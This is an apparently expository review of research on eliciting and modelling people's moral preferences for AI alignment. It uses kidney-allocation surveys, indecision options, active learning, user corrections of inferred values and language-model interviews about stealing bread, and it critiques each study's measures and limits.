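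Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only six points more than they agreed with strangers. The gap would probably be wider if both comparisons used equal amounts of data. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so they contained less error than the models used to compare a person with themselves, which drew on one session each. The researchers also take the shortfall from the simulated person as evidence that participants changed how they decided, but people who kept the same weights and wavered on close calls would fall short in the same way.

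Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of random pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This effect is weak, but it is better evidence of real change than the average level of agreement, because noise of a constant size would make models from sessions two days apart disagree as much as models from sessions eight days apart.

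### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 people at the median on both measures and then looked at how their fitted models developed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features from the start, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first, then narrowed down in the same way |
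| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features throughout, and changed their relative importance considerably |

They propose that people in the top two rows simplified their rule. They think people in the third row kept a complicated rule that often ranked the two patients nearly equal, so their answers varied even though the rule stayed the same. They suggest that people in the bottom row either treated each pair as a fresh problem or answered partly at random. People in the bottom row spent less time on each pair than those in the third row, which makes careful deliberation a less likely explanation.

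These descriptions are plausible, but the bottom row needs caution. The measure of change in feature importance is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up, and it would do so even for someone who answered at random in every session. That person's fitted model would also appear to use many features, since random answers wouldn't make any feature clearly more important than the others. The measure used to sort people by model stability is also a running total. Unless the researchers adjusted for missing sessions, the 86 people who completed only three would tend to count as unstable because their totals have fewer terms. The groups were also split at the median, so half the participants would be classed as having unstable models however consistent everyone was.

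### The effect on prediction

An AI system trained on these people's answers would predict some people much less accurately than others. The researchers trained a separate neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained one language model, GPT-2, on everyone's pooled answers. The difference between the two groups was then only 5 points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

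A better-designed network could not remove all of the 16 points, because no model can predict an answer that the person would change the next time they were asked.

The researchers also tested whether the models became less accurate over time. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. For models trained on the second session, the trend was too weak to be sure of. The published regression for the first session implies an increase of roughly four percentage points between the 10th and 240th questions after training. Over a week or so, drift therefore caused fewer errors than the inconsistency that was present from the start.

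### A change of mind or a tired participant

A participant might weigh life-years, dependants and waiting time in the first session, but decide almost entirely by life-years by the fourth. She may have realised after two hundred cases that life-years are what she really cares about. This would be a clear example of preference construction, and her later answers would be the better guide to her preferences. But she may also be bored and looking at one number to get through another 22-minute session quickly, in which case her earlier answers would be better.

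Both explanations predict the same choices, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. More elaborate experiments could help a little. For example, a researcher could invite people back after a month's rest, when tiredness should have worn off but a considered view should remain. But a habit might also survive the break, and people might forget a considered view. Asking people for their reasons is more direct.

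The study asked the people who finished all five sessions to score and rank the features and to describe their strategy. People with stable answers tended to give scores that differed more from the importance implied by their choices than other people's scores did, though the evidence for this is borderline. They used few features but reported that several mattered. This could mean that people don't know how they decide, or that they were stating which facts ought to matter, which is closer to an abstract ethical preference than to a description of their own behaviour.

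### What people said about their reasoning

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public, held between January and July 2024. The researchers asked them to imagine being community members on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. After the opening questions about relevant features, each person judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. One pair was tailored to the features that person had named, and the other two were the first two controversial pairs from Boerstler's Study Two.

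Participants' explanations show that they reached their decisions in different ways. One pair compared a patient with 10 years of life and one dependant to a patient with 20 years and no dependants. One participant found the choice really difficult and decided by years of life. Another thought the advantages on each side cancelled out and gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. A third said that years of life came first and that dependants mattered only if the years were close. Others gave each patient points and added them up.

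Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Several cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One explained that she didn't want to weigh one child losing a parent against two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations." Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Two participants counted dependants only if the dependants or the patient were young.

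Four people changed their opinion about a feature during the conversation. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer. Missing information may also explain some of the instability in the repeated surveys, since a person who imagines the dependant as a small child on Monday and as an adult on Thursday could choose differently without any change in values.

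These accounts are not a reliable record of how people decided. In Hall's experiment, volunteers readily gave reasons for ratings that were the opposite of their own, and participants in the kidney study may also have thought of some of their reasons after choosing. Each person saw only three pairs, so the researchers couldn't check whether people's stated rules predicted their decisions. When asked how they had decided, many participants instead described the policy they would recommend. That is a problem for a study of how people make decisions, but for anyone interested in abstract preferences, it shows that how people decide can differ from the policy they would recommend, and that interviewers need to ask about each separately.

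### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

Many interviewees thought a weighted sum of the features, as in the usual linear models, was the closest description of how they decided, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. A weighted sum is a fairly good description of those who awarded points, but it misdescribes those who used thresholds.

Suppose a person thinks that having dependants is worth five extra years of life, however many there are. A linear model has to give every dependant the same value. If the survey uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependants equally often, the best straight-line approximation to this person's rule is 1.5 years per dependant. The table shows two pairs that the model gets wrong.

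| Patient A | Patient B | Person's scores for A and B | Linear model's scores for A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years, 1 dependant | 13 years, no dependants | 15 and 13, chooses A | 11.5 and 13, predicts B |
| 12 years, 3 dependants | 14 years, 1 dependant | 17 and 19, chooses B | 16.5 and 15.5, predicts A |

The model undervalues having a dependant at all and overvalues having several. A researcher who didn't know the person's rule might attribute both errors to inconsistency, although the person followed the rule perfectly. A sum of separate weights also can't express cases where the importance of one feature depends on another, as with people who care about dependants only if the patient is young.

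Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build models that more closely match how people described making their decisions. The models first edit each feature, for instance by ignoring it, reducing it to a yes or no (such as whether a patient has dependants) or giving each additional unit less value. The editing rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. The models then combine the edited features, either by counting how many favour each patient or by using the Bradley-Terry formula. They predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier models.

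So a model that people can recognise as their own reasoning need not be less accurate. But two models can predict most of a person's choices equally well even if only one of them counts a third child. A hospital that adopted either model as its rule would therefore be deciding whether a third child should count.

### Letting people flip a coin

All of these surveys forced people to pick a patient. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. About 120 Americans answered 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of young dependants. Half had to pick a patient, while the rest could also answer "flip a coin", which they did in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

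On one question, 35 of the 62 people who had the option of a coin flip chose it, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. In the group without a coin, 54 of 60 people, or 90%, chose the popular patient. If people flipped the coin only when they had no preference between the patients, forcing them to choose would have split those 35 votes about evenly, giving the popular patient about 64% of the vote. If the two groups were alike, nearly all of the 35 would instead have picked the popular patient when forced to choose.

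McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was allowed. They evidently noticed the extra drink and thought it was too small a reason to let somebody die. A forced choice turns that slight preference into near unanimity, and a system trained on the answers would learn to penalise a drink that most people wanted to disregard.

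This also makes stability harder to interpret. A person who always picks the lighter drinker has a response stability of 100%, but may not believe that the difference in drinking should decide who gets the kidney. High stability shows that the answer is repeatable, but the preference behind it can be strong or trivial.

In a second study, 132 people with the coin and 132 without it each judged 40 random pairs. The researchers wrote a mathematical model for each of several possible reasons for declining, and tested which best predicted each person's held-out answers. They excluded 26 people who never used the coin. Of the remaining 106, 29 best fitted a model in which people decline when the patients score about the same, and 22 best fitted one in which they decline when both patients seem highly deserving. A general-purpose neural network was best for another 30, but its predictions don't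 show why they declined. Hardly anyone fitted a model in which people decline unless one patient is better in every respect, which is a stricter notion of conflict than the one Flanigan and Si use. Each model had only 20 answers to learn from, so the finding that people decline for different reasons is more reliable than the classification of any individual.

Choosing the coin is also ambiguous, since it can mean "I can't decide", "I don't want to be responsible" or "both patients deserve an equal chance". Someone who means the last of these has decided on a policy, a lottery, which some people think is the fairest one. A better survey would offer these answers separately. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which gave language models the same kind of choice, tried replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", and researchers could easily do the same with people.

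No participant in these studies had the option of a coin flip and also answered repeated questions over several days. Combining the two would show how much of the 14% instability comes from people who would rather not have chosen. If they would have picked the coin flip every time, their view was stable and the forced choice made it look unstable.

### Which answer should a system follow?

If someone chose patient A six times and patient B four times, a system acting for them needs a rule for handling the inconsistency. Following the majority, the latest answer or the earliest answer is defensible, and the right choice depends on why the answers changed. The table is based largely on suggestions by Keswani and colleagues.

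| Why the answers changed | What to follow |
| --- | --- |
| Random slips around a settled view | The most frequent answer |
| Boredom or tiredness | Answers from when the person was still considering all the facts |
| The person worked out what they think | The later answers |
| The person has no settled view yet | None of them so far: ask more, or show the person where they disagree with themselves |

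Some software gives recent choices more weight, and other software treats unusual answers as noise. Either method can be a mistake if the researcher misjudges why a participant's answers changed. The first would give the most weight to shortcuts a participant took when tired, and the second could erase a real change of mind.

Discarding all inconsistent answers is a poor general solution. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes but not constructed preferences. Among 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical chatbot exchange very different ratings, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Inconsistent answers to the kidney pairs would mostly be constructed preferences, since years of life and dependants are real considerations on both sides. For these, Ghafouri and colleagues advise better questions and cautious interpretation. Discarding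 the answers would also remove the close calls, which carry the most information about a person's trade-offs. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, discarding undecided answers made the learned weights worse.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a standard called reflective endorsement, under which a system did well if the person, looking back from the end of the period, still supports what happened. This avoids treating a momentary choice as final, and it suits someone who has worked out what they think. But the judgment depends on the person's state at the end, and the participant who no longer reads all the facts by session five might endorse her shortcut too. The paper mentions that endorsement could instead be required over a longer window, which would help with a passing mood but not with a lasting habit caused by the questioning itself.

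When the person is still available, it seems better to ask them than to pick one of these rules for them. A researcher could show them the two patients and their own conflicting answers, and ask whether they now favour one patient, would rather leave the choice to chance, or think the difference between the patients should not count. Their answer could also be unstable, but it would at least be a judgment about the conflict. Neither of the repeated studies did this, so people who changed their answers were never asked which ones they stood by.

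## Choosing the next dilemma and letting people correct what was inferred

The kidney surveys did not adapt their questions to the person answering. Two dynamic methods still have people choose between two options but are meant to get more information from each answer. One is active learning, in which software uses the answers so far to decide which comparison to show next. The other shows people what the software has inferred about their values and lets them correct it.

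The choice of question matters because people can answer only a small share of the possible questions. Comparing every pair among just 15 options takes 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 judgments, as *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes.

### How active learning picks a question

Active learning repeats a short cycle:

1. The software keeps a set of possible preference models, with a probability for each.
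2. For every available comparison, it calculates how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty about which model is right, on average. It asks the comparison with the largest expected reduction.
3. It raises the probability of the models that predicted the person's answer and lowers the probability of the others.
4. It returns to step 2, until the uncertainty is small enough or the person has had enough.

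Suppose a researcher has narrowed someone's weights to three equally likely possibilities. In model A, each year of life has a weight of 0.05 and dependants have no weight. In model B, each year has a weight of 0.1 and each dependant 0.5, and in model C the weights are 0.2 and 1.5. These are the weights of the three people who had a 62% chance of choosing 20 years of life over 10 years and one dependant. The table shows the chance of choosing the first patient in that comparison and in two others.

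| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Model C | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years and no dependants, or 10 years and 1 dependant | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0 bits |
| 10 years and 1 dependant, or 10 years and no dependants | 50% | 62% | 82% | 0.06 bits |
| 10 years and 3 dependants, or 20 years and no dependants | 38% | 62% | 92% | 0.17 bits |

The last column comes from this rule:

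expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if we knew the model

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. In the bottom row, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.94 bits. If we knew the person's weights, it would average 0.77 bits, a reduction of 0.17. In the top row, knowing the weights would not reduce the uncertainty at all. A good question is therefore one whose answer we are unsure of now but could predict much better if we knew the person's weights.

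The software asks the bottom question. If the person chooses the patient with three dependants, the probabilities of A, B and C go from 33% each to 20%, 32% and 48%. A similar question answered in the same direction would then change them to 10%, 28% and 62%. If the person had first chosen the patient with 20 years instead, the probabilities would have gone from 33% each to 58%, 35% and 7%. Progress is slow even with the best question, because identifying one of three equally likely models takes 1.58 bits.

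*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same rule to teach robots what people want. A simpler rule is to take the single model that fits best so far and choose the comparison whose two options it scores most nearly equal. In the example, if model B fitted best, this rule would not favour any of the three questions, since B predicts 62% for each.

The best question to ask next also depends on what the researcher wants to find out. The method in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* is designed only to find the best option, so it re-ranks the options after every answer and takes the next missing comparison from the top of the ranking. That suits a committee that has to pick one policy. Someone studying ethical views would also want to know how people trade off values among options they would reject.

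### Simulated people who change their minds or make mistakes

Since each question depends on earlier answers, a misleading answer may do more damage than it would in a fixed survey. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated people, who chose between cases described by 3 to 15 features. Most of the simulated people had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each feature. The software asked 5 to 50 questions, each time drawing 1,000 random comparisons and picking the best by either the information rule or the closest-call rule. The researchers then measured how many of 1,000 new choices the learned weights predicted, averaged over 50 simulated people, and compared this with the result of asking random questions.

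| What the simulated people did | Where active learning beat random questions | Where it did no better, or worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept the same weights and made no errors | Everywhere, with both rules | Nowhere |
| Dropped all but their most important feature | 5 features, change after question 10: the information rule was ahead within 10 more questions | 10 features, change after question 20 or 30: both rules were level or behind up to question 50 |
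| Switched to entirely new weights | 5 features: the information rule was ahead within 20 more questions | 10 features: both rules were level or behind |
| Made random errors when comparing the two scores | The information rule, even with a lot of noise | The closest-call rule with a lot of noise |
| Used slightly different weights for every question | Only with little noise | Almost every noise level |
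| Followed if-then rules | Many features: the information rule was slightly ahead after 30 questions | Few features: both rules were level or behind |
| Let the weight of one feature depend on another | Few such links | Many such links |
| Used facts that the software did not have | Few missing facts | Many missing facts |

Active learning most clearly does harm when a person changes their mind late. By question 30, the software has used its questions to refine weights that the person then abandons, and the old answers continue to influence which questions it asks. Random questions also produce outdated answers, but they weren't tailored to the old weights. With a smaller change, in which simulated people narrowed their attention to their four most important features instead of one, active learning recovered and stayed ahead of random questions.

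Some of the real participants in the group's later kidney study relied increasingly on their most important feature, so this kind of change is realistic, though theirs was more gradual. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, which helps only if people's later answers reflect their preferences more accurately.

The results on noise are harder to interpret. Errors in comparing two scores mostly affect close calls, so answers are still reliable when the scores are far apart. If the weights themselves vary, a bigger difference between two patients also makes their scores vary more, so fewer comparisons get reliable answers. However, the two noise settings are not equivalent. By a rough calculation for five to ten features, a setting of 2 for errors in the scores reverses about one in ten answers on random pairs, while a setting of only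 1 for the weights reverses between one in six and one in five. Active learning may have done worse with varying weights partly because there was more noise.

One way to deal with unreliable answers is to avoid the closest calls. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) adds people's likely confidence to the model and searches for informative questions that people can still answer confidently. The bottom question in the worked example is somewhat like this, since a person with model C's weights would answer it the same way 92% of the time. The method has done well on simulated preferences, text summaries and robot tuning, none of which are moral questions.

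Choosing better questions can't make up for a set of models that leaves out how a person decides. If every model in the set is a weighted sum and the person decides by thresholds, active learning can only find the weighted sum that comes closest to describing them. It also can't recover Flanigan and Si's perfectly inseparable priorities, for which every comparison of single cases resembles the top row of the worked example.

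All of these results come from simulations in which nobody got bored and the questions did not influence anyone's values. Real people might find a long run of hard choices exhausting, or might form a view because of them. The simulations show conditions under which active learning could fail, but not how often those conditions occur. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments in which people answer both kinds of question.

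### Ten questions about hospital policies

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023) had already reported a small experiment of that kind, in which 193 online workers compared policies for allocating hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. The software tracked which possible preferences were consistent with a person's answers and used them to choose the next question. The researchers compared the policy it recommended after ten adaptive questions with the one it recommended after ten random questions. Of the 155 people who preferred one of the two, 94 chose the policy based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the other. If people had chosen at random, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

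So active learning can help real people on an ethical question, even with only ten answers. However, 39% of those with a preference favoured the policy based on random questions. The participants compared policies rather than patients. This makes the method more useful for abstract ethical preferences, if the descriptions mention the overall patterns people care about. The test does not show whether people would have liked the recommended policy a month later.

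### Ten named values

Active learning needs a list of features to put weights on, and a dilemma written in ordinary prose, unlike a kidney survey, doesn't supply one. Two actions can differ in thousands of ways, and a choice between them does not show which difference mattered. If a student chose Brown University over Penn State, most of us would assume the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), the source of this example, uses a language model to narrow down the explanations.

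The researchers gave the language model 100 pairs of actions from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas and had it write five reasons for choosing each action. The model grouped the reasons into themes and condensed the themes into named dimensions. The researchers used ten of these: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. The model also judged which of two actions ranked higher on each dimension, and these judgments gave every action a score on every dimension. Finally, the researchers linked the scores to an encoder, a program that turns each action's text into 4,096 numbers, so that a person's choices could be summarized with ten weights instead of 4,096.

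The list is odd for a study of ethics because it has no dimension for fairness or for harm to others, and several of the ten, such as creativity and decisiveness, sound more like character traits. Someone who chose an action because it was fair would appear to value whichever listed qualities fair actions happen to share. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the list against any outside classification of values and that it may reflect biases of the language model. Their question to participants, "Which action is more ethical or understandable?", also combines two judgments, since someone can find a white lie understandable and still think it is wrong.

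### Correcting the inferences

The experiment had 450 participants, who each made 20 choices. One group of 153 only chose. The other two groups also saw three inferences after each choice, about the dimensions on which the two actions differed most. Each inference was a sentence such as "You value Tradition Adherence", with a verb from a five-step scale: downplay, underweight, are neutral about, value, prioritize. One of these groups (146 people) could affirm or remove each inference, while the other (151 people) could move it to any of the five steps.

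For example, someone who would rather keep a relative's illness private than announce it at a family dinner might see that they prioritize privacy and value tradition. If tradition had nothing to do with it, they could remove the second sentence or change it to "are neutral about". The software averages these responses for each dimension and uses the averages as a target when it fits the weights. It looks for the weights that minimize

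misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the target)²

The number λ discourages extreme weights, and μ determines how much the corrections count compared with the choices. If μ is zero, the software ignores the corrections.

The researchers measured accuracy by fitting the model to all but one of a person's choices, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each choice. They ran a parallel study in which 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. The table shows the gains in accuracy in percentage points. It also shows, on a six-point scale, how strongly people preferred the summary of their values that included their corrections. Positive numbers mean they preferred that summary.

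| Comparison | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Preference for the corrected summary, dilemmas | Preference for the corrected summary, films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten named dimensions against ten random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Affirming or removing inferences, against the same dimensions without corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
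| Re-rating inferences, against the same dimensions without corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The rows have different baselines. The 8.1-point gain is over a model that also had ten weights, but applied them to ten random directions in the space of the encoder's 4,096 numbers. The gain shows that the named dimensions carry relevant information, though random directions are easy to beat. A harder comparison used the ten directions along which the encoded texts vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films, and they have the advantage that people can read them. The 4.5- and 2.3-point gains are over baselines that already used the named dimensions, so they are in addition to whatever the dimensions contribute.

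### How much the corrections contributed

The gains from corrections depend on the value of μ. The published figures use values of μ and λ that the researchers chose after the experiment by testing them on other participants. With the values the software used during the experiment, the gains on dilemmas were 1.8 points for affirming or removing and 1.1 for re-rating, and the re-rating gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Those settings gave the corrections too much influence. A developer working on a new subject would need a pilot study to find a good value of μ, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend one with about 50 people.

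The difference between 4.5 and 2.3 is small enough to be due to chance, and for films the order was reversed. A real advantage for removing inferences would be surprising, because re-rating an inference lets people express everything that removing it does, and more. Corrections helped most when the software had seen few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without corrections converged, so corrections mainly reduced the number of choices needed.

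Some of the gain may come from the inferences themselves rather than from people's judgment of them. The software derives each inference from the choice a person has just made, so someone who affirmed every sentence without reading it would still give the model a target based on their own choices. Such a target can make weights estimated from only 20 answers more stable. A control group for which the software affirmed everything automatically would show how much the human corrections add. This comparison matters because people do accept wrong descriptions of their views, as Hall's volunteers did with the reversed statements.

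In the film study, letting participants affirm or remove inferences did not improve predictions of which film they would choose. Yet they clearly preferred the corrected summary and rated the predictions based on it as more accurate, perhaps because they recognized their own edits. A person who has just removed "You love action intensity" several times will probably find a summary without it more convincing, whether or not they keep choosing action films. A high approval rating is therefore weak evidence that software can predict what someone will choose.

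For abstract ethical preferences, a person's approval has some value beyond helping to predict their choices. Someone who keeps choosing the discreet option may still reject "prioritizes privacy" as a principle for a system to follow on their behalf, and a model that only predicted their choices would miss this. But the participants judged only which summary was more accurate, so their judgments don't show which values they wanted a system to act on.

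The inferences adapted to each person's choices, but the questions did not. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to future work to develop software that uses both the choices and the corrections to select the next dilemma.

### When choices and stated motives disagree

People can also explain a choice in their own words instead of reacting to a list of inferences, and the explanation may conflict with what the choice seems to imply. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) studied such conflicts in a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving things to the market, and 876 of them also wrote at least one motive for their choices. Annotators had labelled the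 values in these texts, and the researchers used the five most frequent.

To infer values from the points alone, they first used the motives of all participants to list which values were relevant to each option. A person's score for a value was the total points they gave to the options it was relevant to. This gave an absurd result for cost-effectiveness, which was relevant to all six options and so scored 100 and came first, or joint first, for everyone, however they distributed their points.

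The written motives can correct this. Suppose someone gives 30 points to the market option and writes only that somebody needs to take charge, which counts as mentioning leadership. The researchers assume that people will mention any value that influenced their choice. For that option, their method therefore ignores any value that ranked above leadership but wasn't mentioned. The table shows the effect on one of their examples, in which the other 70 points go to four other options.

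| Value | Score from the points alone | Score after the written motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

One sentence moves leadership above cooperation, and cost-effectiveness no longer has a clear lead. The assumption behind this is questionable, because people may leave out a reason that seems too obvious to mention or give one that sounds better than their real one. Someone who installs solar panels to save money might write about the climate.

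To test the method, two evaluators read participants' points and texts and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Combining points and motives matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as using points alone, but motives alone did almost as well as the combination. The 2.64 figure also covers only the cases on which the evaluators agreed, which were 122 of the 269 they both judged. Since they disagreed on more than half, matching their judgments is a doubtful standard. The participants never said whether the inferred values were right.

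Liscio and colleagues also wanted to use the conflicts to decide whom to question. Their software ranks each person's values once from the points and once from the motives, then selects the people whose two rankings differ most. These people say whether the software interpreted their texts correctly, and their answers help improve its interpretation of everyone else's texts. The survey had already ended, so the researchers simulated this step by using the annotators' labels as the participants' replies. They started with the labels for 10% of the participants and added the labels for 39 more people at a time.

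Selecting people by their conflicts worked no better than selecting them at random or choosing the texts for which the software's predictions were least certain. All three came close to the accuracy of training on all the data after training on about 30% of the texts. One reason is that the people with the largest conflicts had often written very little. Their motives mentioned few values, so most of the ranking was tied, which put it far from the ranking based on points. Large conflicts were also too common to single out unusual people. The average distance between a person's two rankings was 8 out of a possible 20.

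The simulation used labels from a finished survey, so it could measure only how quickly the software learned to label texts. Liscio and colleagues also hoped that people who saw a conflict between their points and their motives would reconsider and perhaps change one of them, but the simulation couldn't test this.

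## A five-minute interview about stealing bread

Active learning selects from comparisons that somebody has already written. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the questions instead, an approach they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It needs no fixed set of dilemmas or list of features to weigh, because it records a person's values as the text of the conversation. They tried it on three subjects: which online articles people would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are much stronger.

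### Three kinds of question

GPT-4 received the topic, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the question that would reveal the most beyond what the person had already said. Active learning has the same goal, but this method relies on GPT-4 to choose a good question instead of calculating how informative each one is. Each interviewed participant spent five minutes on one kind of question and could type replies of any length.

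| Kind of question | What GPT-4 asked one participant | What the participant replied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge case | Is it ethical to take bread from a large company that would not notice the loss, if you are not in urgent need yourself but have a family to feed? | Probably fine for feeding the family, but not as a way of getting back at the company |
| Yes or no | Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child? And if you could afford the bread but the shop is closed? | Yes, because a child needs help. No, because it would damage the shop |
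| Open question | How do hunger and poverty affect the ethics of stealing bread? | It is a tragedy that people can't afford food, and although stealing is wrong, stealing to survive is not immoral |

The three formats differ less than their names suggest. The person who judged the edge case distinguished between motives without prompting from GPT-4, and the person who answered yes-or-no questions also gave reasons. The open question came closest to eliciting a principle directly.

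A comparison group wrote a paragraph instead of being interviewed. They had up to five minutes to explain when they thought stealing bread was moral, in enough detail for a reader to make the same judgments.

### How the researchers scored an interview

Everyone then judged new situations involving stolen bread, which the researchers had written by hand. GPT-4 read each person's conversation or paragraph and estimated the probability that they would call each theft permissible. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person answered yes and 0.2 when they answered no.

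Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the conversation up to the end of each minute and calculated how much its score had improved since before it knew anything about the person. They plotted these gains against time and measured the area under the curve, which rewards speed as well as accuracy. Suppose two interviews both end with a gain of 0.10, but one reaches it after one minute, while the other stays at zero for three minutes and reaches it after four. Over five minutes, the areas are 0.45 and 0.15.

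This score can rise when GPT-4 becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose GPT-4 leans towards the right answer in 70% of cases. If it gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever answer it favours, its average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If an interview only makes it certain of the same guesses, the average rises to 0.70. Li and colleagues also measured whether GPT-4 gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to the ones they reject. Added confidence alone would not improve this second measure. The broad pattern was the same, but the gains over asking nothing were smaller and more variable, especially for open questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's poorly calibrated probabilities. The smaller gains also suggest that some of the improvement on the main measure came from added confidence.

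### What the bread interviews achieved

The study had 388 participants across the three subjects, with roughly 20 to 30 people for each method in each subject. Of the 121 who answered questions about bread, 30 wrote a paragraph, 30 judged edge cases, 30 answered yes-or-no questions and 31 answered open questions.

GPT-4 predicted people's verdicts on stealing bread significantly better after an interview than with no information about them. Interviews with yes-or-no questions also did better than written paragraphs, but no difference between interviews and paragraphs was statistically significant. With about 30 people per group, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was large, around 0.7 standard deviations or more. It therefore leaves open whether interviews work better than paragraphs for this question. On articles and email addresses, some interviews did significantly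 better than the alternatives.

A baseline that asks participants nothing is also easy to beat. Li and colleagues did not compare the interviews with predicting the answer most other participants gave, so part of the improvement could come from correcting GPT-4's assumptions about people in general.

People who wrote about stealing bread rated their own paragraph's coverage 5.4 out of 7 at first, but only 4.8 after seeing the test cases. Some stated rules were also wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People probably make the same mistake with moral rules, since it is hard to think of every exception in five minutes. An interviewer might be able to fix these problems, and participants rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing.

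Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace the participants as well, which would make such research much cheaper. They told it to answer as, for example, a follower of Kant, a utilitarian or an ethical egoist. In the other two topics, the methods that worked best on simulated people tended to work best on real ones. In the bread dilemma, the simulations did not predict which methods would work on real people. Li and colleagues suggest that a one-line description of a person may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. The descriptions were also unrealistic, since few people follow one moral theory consistently.

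An interview might also change the views it is supposed to record. For each test question, the researchers compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and saw no sign of a shift. However, with 91 people in one group and 30 in the other, a gap of ten percentage points on a single bread case could easily be due to chance, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the overall share. Writing a paragraph may also shape a person's view, and the study had no group that did neither.

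People could also look back at their earlier replies while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to go with their intuition if it conflicted with those replies, but could not check that they did. Anyone who relied on their earlier replies instead would have made the interview look more accurate than it was.

### Do adaptive questions beat fixed ones?

The bread study can't show whether adapting the questions to the person helps, because it compared the interview with a written paragraph rather than a fixed list of questions. Several later studies come closer to testing this.

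Adaptive interviews get people to say more. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. In one version, people chose an answer and then responded to one fixed question about it, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" In another, a language model asked up to three follow-up questions based on what they had written. People who talked to the model gave more reasons and more specific ones, and were no less satisfied with the survey. But they also answered more questions, so the extra detail may not be due to adaptation. The study did not test whether the reasons helped predict anything.

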